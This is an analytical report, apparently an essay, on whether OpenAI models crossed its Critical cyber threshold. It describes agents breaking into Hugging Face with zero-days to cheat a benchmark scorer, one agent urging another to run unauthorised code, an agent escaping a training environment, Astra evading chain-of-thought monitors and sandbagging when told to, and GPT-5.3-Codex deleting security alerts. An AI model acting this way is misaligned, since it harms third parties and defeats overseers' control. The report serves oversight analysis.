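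The seven questions METR and OpenAI had agreed on did not include the research model's level under the Preparedness Framework. The investigators also did not judge how serious the security breach was, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Neither side can therefore cite METR as having settled whether the model was Critical, but METR's findings about how the agents worked are still some of the best evidence on the question.

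### Could the models find zero-days in many critical systems?

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions. To meet the zero-day condition, a model with tools must be able, without human intervention, to find zero-days "of all severity levels" and turn them into working exploits, and it must be able to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". To meet the novel-attack condition, a model must be able to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person has given it "only a high level desired goal".

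The July evidence does not establish that the research model met the zero-day condition. The model probably met the novel-attack condition, although that depends on how one reads "novel" and "hardened".

The agents clearly met part of the zero-day condition, because they worked without human intervention. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". People had designed the test and started the agents, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target or guided the break-in. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted a message telling it to go ahead, which the first agent treated as permission.

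The agents also had functional zero-day exploits, which gave them private files, credentials and control of servers. OpenAI's timeline lists two in Hugging Face's software. The agents used several more against Artifactory, a commercial program that OpenAI ran on its own network to supply software packages.

"All severity levels" is harder to judge. Security specialists commonly grade flaws from low to critical by how much an attacker could do with them. Minor flaws are easier to find, so the phrase presumably means that the model must be able to find the worst ones too. Several of the agents' exploits let them run commands remotely on someone else's servers, which is usually among the most serious things a flaw can allow.

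Johnston nevertheless suspected that OpenAI might require something more, such as control over the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system. Agents exploited a kernel flaw inside OpenAI on July 19, but the flaw was already public and they adapted an existing exploit, so it was not a zero-day. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify a severity scale, so the meaning of this phrase remains unsettled.

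The evidence falls furthest short on the requirement for "many" systems. The 41 Hugging Face workers were doing the same job with the same software, so they count as one system. OpenAI reported that its agents had also got into four accounts on other services, but they used exposed credentials rather than zero-days. That leaves zero-days in two main systems, Hugging Face's data-processing software and Artifactory.

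The threshold is about what a model can do, and one incident could hardly have demonstrated success against many systems. A model that broke into two unrelated systems in a few days, without anyone asking it to, could plausibly break into others. To find out, OpenAI would have to test it on a range of well-defended targets. ExploitGym scores would not settle the question because the test specifies which flaw to use. OpenAI has not set a high number of systems for the threshold, since the expert-led tests it described when it rated Astra Critical involved one browser and one operating system.

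It is also unclear whether the agents broke into "critical systems". Many developers depend on Hugging Face, but it isn't critical in the way a power grid or a hospital is. OpenAI includes its own infrastructure among the targets it worries about, and agents did take over part of that infrastructure in July. But they reached only research systems, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

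### Could they carry out a new kind of attack?

The case for Critical is much stronger under the novel-attack condition, because it does not include the words "many", "critical systems" or "all severity levels".

The agents planned and carried out the attack from end to end. They found a way in, extended their access and took private data. OpenAI's technical report says the group "successfully completed its objectives", which seems to conflict with METR's finding that by July 13 the agents had not discovered a general way to fool the scorer. But OpenAI's condition is about executing an attack, so the break-in counts even if it yielded nothing useful.

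Whether the strategy was novel is more debatable. OpenAI's framework gives two examples of novel operations, those using new zero-days and those using new methods of "command-and-control" (sending orders to hacked machines). The agents used new zero-days and improvised their own channel for sending orders to Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI also wrote in its July 21 statement that advanced models can "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems". The attack therefore looks novel by OpenAI's own examples and description.

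A reasonable objection to this reading is that if a single new zero-day makes a strategy novel, the novel-attack condition is far easier to meet than the zero-day condition. It would be odd for OpenAI to ask for exploits in many critical systems when one would do. A condition that one zero-day could satisfy would also be odd in a threshold that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described in 2025 as sounding "extremely high". A strategy is normally a plan, and the plan in July was familiar. Human intruders also start with stolen credentials, gain a foothold, and move from machine to machine. OpenAI's technical report compares the agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by human groups and says that such agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

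The attack was new mainly because of who carried it out. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The attack fits OpenAI's examples, which are the better guide to what OpenAI meant by "novel". Someone who thinks that "novel" should mean a new type of plan could fairly say that a new kind of attacker isn't enough. Nolan's paraphrase, "an entirely new attack strategy", would support them, but the word "entirely" does not appear in the threshold.

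The agents also had very little guidance. OpenAI had asked each of them to exploit a particular program through a particular flaw, not to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that under the instructions, any other method would count as failure. The agents came up with the target and the plan themselves, which is arguably more than the threshold requires.

A model that can devise an attack to cheat on a test could presumably also devise one when a person asked for it directly, even if OpenAI gave the agents a precise technical task and not a "high level desired goal". Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's technical report leaves out the exact prompt. Many agents received detailed assignments, but these came from other agents, so they are no evidence that the models needed a person to direct them.

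### Were the targets hardened?

Both conditions require hardened targets, but OpenAI has not defined "hardened". In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". This is the most quotable evidence for a Critical rating because it uses the same word as the threshold. However, OpenAI was drawing lessons for security teams in that passage, not applying its Preparedness Framework. It also had a reason to describe the defences as strong, because its own network's defences were among those that failed.

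Some evidence suggests that the targets were easier to attack than those the threshold is meant to cover. The agents started with Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet. Inside OpenAI, many separate test runs shared a single credential for Artifactory, and OpenAI concedes that it needed stronger controls. When it later tested Astra, it used "a hardened browser and operating system". Widely used products of that kind have usually been attacked and repaired for years, which makes them a tougher test than one company's data-processing servers.

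On the other hand, the exposed credentials gave the agents only the access that ordinary Hugging Face users have, and the agents still had to find zero-days to get into the production systems. Hugging Face's security team also detected and stopped the intrusion. Large, careful organisations leak credentials too, and hardening a system doesn't remove every weakness. If every successful break-in proved that the target had not been hardened, no model could reach the Critical level.

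Hugging Face would probably count as "reasonably hardened", the phrase OpenAI uses for its High level. The experts' case is weakest on whether it was hardened enough for Critical. OpenAI could help by explaining how the hardening required for the two levels differs. If it thinks these environments were hardened enough to be described that way in an incident report but not enough to meet its threshold, it should say why.

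### Does an attack by 700 agents count as the work of one model?

OpenAI's threshold describes what "a model" can do, but about 700 agents carried out the attack. OpenAI wrote that by pooling their work, the agents became far more capable than any one of them might have been alone. METR agrees that the group did things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with a great deal of time. For example, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own test so that others could learn from the result.

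If the threshold means one agent working alone, the July attack doesn't show that the research model reached it. But this would be a strange way to measure a model, because nearly all the attackers were copies of the same one, and running more copies is a way of using more computing power on it. An attacker who got hold of the model would not limit themselves to a single copy. OpenAI's framework also commits the company to testing models with the best available scaffolds, and a system that lets many copies work together is one kind of scaffold.

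Individual agents also made the most important discoveries in the break-in. One found working credentials on July 10 and, early the next morning, a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private files. That afternoon, another became able to run commands on those servers. METR thinks some achievements needed a group, but these were mostly attempts to fool the scorer. OpenAI's technical report attributes the main series of break-ins to "an instance" of the research model, although METR's more detailed account divides the work among several agents.

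The objection is much more convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit against Hugging Face and ran code on a worker, but the company's systems blocked its attempts to get further. Another read private data with a credential it found in the shared messages. This shows that Sol could follow an attack already under way, but is weak evidence that it could have devised one. On August 7, OpenAI said that it had assessed Sol as High and not Critical, and nothing in the published record of the attack contradicts that.

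### Do the reduced safeguards or the faulty test change the answer?

The reduced safeguards don't rule out calling the research model Critical, because OpenAI deliberately measures capabilities with safeguards reduced. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding infrastructure. This is encouraging about the safeguards, but it describes how the model tends to behave and doesn't show that the model is less capable.

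A better objection is that OpenAI let some of the agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can, and those that did so were more likely to join the shared message board. Under OpenAI's framework, tests should approximate what an adversary could extract from a model that the company might release. No customer could have rented this research model, let alone hundreds of copies with that much computing power.

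But the Critical level is also meant to protect people while a model is still in development. At that stage, the relevant capabilities are the ones the model has inside OpenAI, where it had those budgets and where the attack began.

The test was also faulty. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. METR concluded that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

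This explains much of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not how they were able to. OpenAI's setup made it easier for them to get onto the internet and work together, so their escape may make them look more skilled than they are. But Hugging Face's servers were not part of the setup, and the agents needed new exploits to get into them.

The mistakes may even have made the research model more capable, and it would still have any abilities it gained by accident. OpenAI trained it during a period when agents had unintended access to the internet and to each other's messages. The company later found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them during one training run that contributed to the model, and that training had sometimes rewarded this.

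### Did OpenAI ever rate the research model?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rating for the research model. Its August 7 post gives Sol's level but does not mention the research model. The section of its technical report that introduces the model covers its size, training and part in the attack. OpenAI's August 26 summary says "Astra-class models" might have Critical capabilities, but gives no level for the model that led the attack.

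On September 1, OpenAI called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level". That would be true even if the research model had Critical capabilities, as long as OpenAI had never formally rated it. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra "our first model to reach" the Critical level, which, taken literally, means that the research model had not reached it. Fortune (2026) reported a narrower claim, that Astra was the first such model OpenAI planned to release, but OpenAI's posts don't contain that qualification.

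If OpenAI concluded that the research model was below Critical, it has not shown how it reached that conclusion. It may have tested the model and kept the results private, or it may never have made a formal decision. In the second case, "first to reach" would mean "first that we rated". The ExploitGym runs from July would be poor evidence for or against a Critical rating because so many of the agents were trying to cheat.

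It is unclear whether OpenAI's framework required the company to rate the research model. The framework covers models that OpenAI plans to release, as well as significant agents that it uses only internally, if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". OpenAI says that only a small number of its staff used the model, and that it was about the same size as Sol but more capable. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

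A Critical rating would have required OpenAI to stop developing the model, which it did anyway. By July 23, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, and on July 25, the day Nolan's article appeared, it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. After that date, a rating would have changed little for this model, but it would still have mattered for the public record and for how OpenAI applied the threshold to its next models.

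Shutting the model down also made the question harder to answer, because METR could not run it and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't either. But OpenAI said it had encrypted the model and put it in restricted storage, so the company could presumably still test it against well-defended systems and publish the result.

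## Astra: the first model OpenAI itself rated Critical

OpenAI does not appear to have rated the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Less than two weeks after shutting that model down, it had to rate Astra, a model it planned to sell. On August 6, 2026, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) broke the news the next day. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

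Some press coverage conflated the first two steps. On August 18, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI cited only "preliminary evidence" that day that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

OpenAI's rating covers the unrestricted model, not the more limited product it put on sale. At launch, customers could use the product for defensive work such as checking code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme.

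### OpenAI's evidence for the rating

On September 1, OpenAI quoted both the zero-day and novel-attack conditions but did not say which one Astra had met. Its summary of Astra's abilities and most of the evidence it published correspond to the zero-day condition.

Astra's most impressive-sounding result, a 100% score on ExploitBench, is the weakest evidence. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. This covers only half of the zero-day condition, because the model doesn't have to find the flaws. OpenAI also worried that material about the test might have contaminated Astra's training data, in which case Astra might have reproduced some of the answers from it.

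OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and generated far less text. During this test, it also discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers.

Those two zero-days are better evidence than the perfect score because Astra could hardly have memorised flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. It both found and exploited them. But both flaws came up in a test of one browser component, which is far from "many" systems.

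OpenAI also had experts assess Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and built a working attack that escaped its protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control. These are among the most serious attacks on such products, so the results are directly relevant to the terms "hardened" and "all severity levels".

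These results are weaker evidence for "many", since OpenAI reported on one browser and one operating system. A popular browser runs on a vast number of computers, so a flaw in it could reasonably count as a flaw in many systems, but OpenAI has not named the products or said that it counts this way. It also has not described how much the experts helped, which bears on whether the model met the "without human intervention" condition.

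An outside evaluator, the security company Irregular, also tested the model. Part of its test suite, FrontierCyber, sets tasks on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
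| CyScenarioBench (complete attack scenarios) | 27% | 59% |

Astra failed every Elite challenge, which is a reason to doubt that it was far above the threshold. This doesn't show that Astra was below it, because a model can break into many hardened systems and still fail against the hardest ones. The results also help explain why OpenAI rated Sol only High, since Astra did at least twice as well as Sol on every part of the suite that either model could solve.

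Android Central also reported that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack. That is well below its 100% on ExploitBench, but if 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets really are impossible to exploit as intended, Astra solved roughly 60% to 70% of the rest.

The September evidence strongly suggests that Astra could find and exploit zero-days in well-defended products. It includes less evidence on how many systems Astra could defeat, and little on whether Astra could plan and carry out an attack on a whole organisation. OpenAI's posts on August 7 and September 1 don't mention the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders cannot tell what the group recommended.

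### The British government's test

On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published a test that comes much closer to the novel-attack condition. The test used Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that AISI had built. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this was the institute's hardest range so far.

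AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had deliberately left a weak path for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy. It wanted to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a route by itself, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

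AISI tested three of the models after switching off their cyber safeguards. One was GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor that OpenAI launched in November and also rated Critical.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The best result AISI reported in April was that one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had got through a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network.

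AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. The novel-attack condition requires an end-to-end attack against a hardened target, and both models carried one out without human help. AISI reported that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. Whether this makes the strategy "novel" is unclear because of the same ambiguity as in July, but the models at least had to work out a route that nobody had planned for them.

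An error in the setup of AISI's test gave the models more access at the start than intended, so the network was somewhat easier to break into than its design suggests. The test also had no active defenders. Hugging Face's security team locked out OpenAI's agents within about two days, and GPT-6 Astra's median run took nearly as long, so a real company might have stopped it. The result is good evidence that the models can defeat strong static defences, but weaker evidence of how they would do against an active security team.

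AISI published these findings three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. They support OpenAI's earlier rating and fill the largest gap in the evidence OpenAI gave in September.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios reported on August 7 that OpenAI would "slow down" Astra's development, as its framework required. OpenAI has described several partial pauses, but no period in which it stopped all work on Astra.

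| When (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the Hugging Face incident | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Some runs resumed under tighter controls "fairly quickly" |
| Two weeks after the incident, exact dates not given | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | Smaller-scale work, under stricter controls |
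| From August 7 | Work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Training and tests that met them |
| Until August 28 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Work resumed after OpenAI had added two layers of network blocking |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It matters here because it is one of the main ways to make a model more capable, and because an agent in training may take many actions that no person looks at.

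OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra and other hacking-related projects on hold on August 18. Its safety lead, Mia Glaese, told reporters that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

The clearest effects of the Critical threshold are the pause on August 7 and a rule, added the same day, that OpenAI must monitor every use of Astra with tools. The two-week pause is harder to attribute to the threshold. OpenAI wrote in its September 1 account that this pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden its training infrastructure. It might well have paused even if it had never tested Astra.

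OpenAI can make a good argument that it kept to the letter of its promise. In August, it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, so it did not yet have a duty to halt. By the time it reached that conclusion, it believed its safeguards were sufficient, so the duty no longer applied. On this account, OpenAI did more than its promise required, because it restricted Astra weeks before it was sure the model was Critical.

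The weakness of this argument is that it implies the duty to halt never took effect. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before it declared Astra Critical. OpenAI also controls the timing of that declaration because it decides when it has enough evidence. A company could keep collecting evidence until its safeguards were ready and only then announce that a model had crossed the threshold. Nothing published shows that OpenAI did this on purpose, and proving a capability does take time. But outsiders cannot tell from the dates alone whether OpenAI was being careful or waiting for its safeguards.

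The word "specified" is another problem because the 2025 framework gave no details of a Critical standard, so somebody had to write one before work could properly continue. The closest thing to a public version is a short passage in the September 1 post. It requires safeguards that robustly stop attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and that rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. An outsider couldn't use these goals to check whether a given project was safe enough to continue on August 8.

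The September pause, which came after Astra's release, seems to have been the broadest. On September 20, an agent in training used a fault in a network service to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and people began investigating three minutes later, but they took two and a half hours to stop the run.

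In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false. If this alert was of that kind, staff took several times as long as they should have. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for about eleven days. It stopped because its containment had failed, which is arguably a better reason than a model reaching a capability threshold, and no threshold triggered this pause.

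### Should the pause have come in July?

Some experts thought in July that the research model looked Critical. If they were right, OpenAI should have halted that model's development before August. It did shut the model down on July 25, two weeks after the attack began. It is less clear whether it should also have stopped work on Astra and its other strong models at that point.

According to 日本時事新聞, Artifactory, the internal software service that the agents were misusing as a message board, became unstable and went down on July 4, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. A pause on July 5 could have prevented the attack, although OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible for the incident.

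OpenAI was also not monitoring the research model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This is a serious weakness in any rule that starts with a capability rating, because a company that underestimates a model will also fail to apply the protections that a higher rating would have required.

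There was therefore a strong safety case for pausing earlier, but the case that OpenAI broke its promise about Astra is weak, because an attack by a different model did not show what Astra could do. OpenAI reports that its tests pointed to a Critical level only in early August, and it acted on them at once. To show a broken promise, a critic would need evidence that OpenAI could have run those tests sooner or had avoided running them.

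### OpenAI's case that its safeguards were enough

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards were sufficient against both misuse and harmful actions by the model itself.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests or activity), and investigated accounts after suspicious activity. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to users it considers high-risk. It warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by defenders.

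At a refusal rate of 91.5%, about one attempt in twelve still succeeded, and an attacker can keep trying. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its jailbreak evaluations leave out the classifiers and other protections in the finished product, so the refusal rate doesn't measure how often a skilled attacker would get past both the model and those protections.

OpenAI argued that Astra was less likely than Sol to take harmful actions itself. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to all customer use of Astra that involves tools. The monitoring can stop the work if it detects a potentially unauthorised action.

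Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. OpenAI reported on September 3 that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes commit sabotage without the monitors catching it.

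OpenAI replied that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text. This is a fair answer about how Astra behaves today, but it is less reassuring about monitoring as a backup, because a backup matters most when the model is already misbehaving.

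Within a week, on September 9, OpenAI revised the system card to be more cautious. It added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to weigh the results against signs that the model may recognise when it is being tested.

OpenAI also argued that the safeguards in its products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That may be true, but the agents in July were running without those safeguards. The argument supports releasing Astra but does little to show that Astra was safe to develop and test, which the Critical level also requires.

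On September 20, less than three weeks after OpenAI had declared its protections sufficient, an agent got out of a training environment that the company had spent the summer strengthening. The harm appears to have been slight, and the monitoring detected the escape. Still, the incident is further evidence that OpenAI's case was stronger for the product it sold than for the laboratory where it built its next models.

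### Rewriting the rules after reaching them

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework to cover training and release together and to reflect what future models could do. It said it intended to involve outside organisations. The announcement came shortly after the disputed breakup of its Preparedness team. Constantin said the breakup meant that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

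On September 28, during the pause over the escaped agent, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, ideally with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

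OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, explains how the company protects a model at three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it thinks training a model to behave well is not yet reliable enough. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection, and a central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

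OpenAI's thresholds seem to have stayed the same. The company judged Astra by the definition it had published in April 2025, and it was still rating models Critical when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The November document describes the company's practices, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a new edition of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

The duties have changed more. Under the 2025 framework, the strictest rules for development began at Critical. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, which it rated only High. The rules about isolation and internet access apply to frontier models in general. Because rules like these don't depend on a model's rating, a company that underestimates a model is less likely to leave it unprotected.

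The new approach also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when OpenAI should stop. The company used to promise a halt if a model reached Critical. Now it may stop training or hold back a release when the evidence of safety falls short of its standards. This could lead to more pauses than the old rule, as it did in September. But OpenAI decides what counts as enough evidence, and 日本時事新聞 reports only that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, not that it must.

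Much of the Preparedness Framework was never meant to be legally binding. In May, OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to use and evolve" the document, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires. For those parts, the public has only OpenAI's word, and OpenAI can change the wording even when a model reaches a threshold.

A voluntary rule can still constrain a company if it makes the company act against its immediate interests, and the Critical threshold partly did so. OpenAI could have argued that one browser and one operating system were not "many" systems and kept Astra at High. Instead, it announced a rating that was bound to alarm people, delayed a major product, and accepted monitoring that it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

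The promised response was much less binding, because OpenAI had not written it down. It drew up the Critical standard while a finished model was waiting for release, when every strict clause would have delayed the release and cost money. Some of this was unavoidable, since nobody in 2025 could have known exactly which protections a model like Astra would need. But OpenAI had more than a year to publish at least a draft.

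The 2025 framework has the same gap for biological weapons and for AI that does AI research. If OpenAI publishes Critical standards for both before a model reaches that level, outsiders will be able to hold the company to rules it wrote without knowing what it would have to give up to follow them.

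## GPT-5.3-Codex and California's lawsuit: what a company owes once a line is crossed

OpenAI had not specified its Critical safeguards when it had to apply them to Astra. It had published its duties at the High level well in advance, but in February 2026 it and its critics disagreed about what they were. Both sides thought the company should treat GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, but they disputed whether this obliged OpenAI to protect against harmful actions by the model itself as well as misuse by people.

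On January 1, a California law began requiring large AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks. In November, the state sued OpenAI, mainly over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents.

### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary designation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, describes three tests for the skills the company thinks severe cyberattacks require: finding useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, while earlier models had each failed at least one. For example, it completed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

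A model must pass all three tests to be rated High, but passing them does not prove that it deserves the rating, partly because the simulated networks are easier to attack than a hardened target. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attack scenarios. OpenAI wrote that it was not certain the model had High capabilities but could not rule them out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, left out this uncertainty when he said that the model was the first to hit "high" for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

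Despite the uncertainty, OpenAI's precautionary rating triggered the same duties as a proven one. The company accepted this by describing its designation as "activating the associated safeguards".

### The safeguards OpenAI built and the ones it left out

OpenAI did add safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations about hacking, investigated suspicious accounts, and required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. The Safety Advisory Group found that these measures sufficiently minimized the risk.

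An outsider could question that finding. OpenAI reports that AISI took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden hacking requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI replied that people who got past the refusals would still face monitoring and account bans. It would be hard to show that OpenAI broke a promise here, because the framework requires only that safeguards be sufficient, and OpenAI judges whether they are. It would be easier to show that a required safeguard was missing altogether.

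OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. These safeguards are supposed to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deploying GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Nolan.

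OpenAI had answered this in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that readers could think the framework required these safeguards "for any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity". OpenAI wrote that it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

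OpenAI also nearly conceded that it had not met the stricter requirement. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but it reviewed the activity afterwards and so could not stop a harmful action in progress. The company wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. So whether OpenAI kept its promise depends almost entirely on whether the promise included the condition about autonomy.

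### Which reading is better?

The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. OpenAI admits that the wording can suggest that a High cyber rating is enough to trigger these protections. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also read it that way, months before anyone had a reason to argue about it. Nolan reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI looked at the documents after the release and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

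OpenAI's reading makes more sense as a policy than as an interpretation. A model needs more than hacking skills to copy itself out of a company or sabotage the company's research. It would probably also have to pursue a goal through many steps without help, so a model that loses track after an hour is much less dangerous. A company could reasonably reserve its most burdensome protections for models that have both abilities.

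However, the risk described in the framework was that a model skilled at hacking could disable the monitoring around it, and doing so may not take very long. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alerts that the exercise stopped it from finishing. The model then found a key in a log, used it to access the alert system and delete the alerts, and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed this flaw, the model kept trying similar tricks without success.

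The episode shows that the model could defeat a simulated monitoring system within a single exercise. That weakens the argument that protections against misalignment can wait until a model can work independently for long periods. The episode isn't evidence of misalignment itself, because OpenAI had told the model to attack that network.

The timing also counts against OpenAI. It published the narrower reading of the rule on the same day as the system card for a model that would otherwise have required more safeguards. The company says it had only "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, which may well be true. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should still have clarified the rule before the release. That is a fair criticism, because a rule does little to constrain a company that can clarify its meaning after learning what compliance would require.

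OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning more clearly in future versions of the framework, but ten months later it does not appear to have published a new version.

### How OpenAI judged the model's autonomy

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still had to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had neither robust tests for this ability nor a settled threshold. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests models on command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on these proxies, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgement.

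OpenAI used a different standard of proof for each half of its condition. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that capability out, but it concluded that the duty did not apply because it had no evidence that the model was capable of autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed evidence that the model was not capable of it.

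The published evidence is too mixed to settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex can work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But GPT-5.3-Codex failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, and OpenAI's tests of research work indicated that it was not yet equivalent to a good mid-career engineer.

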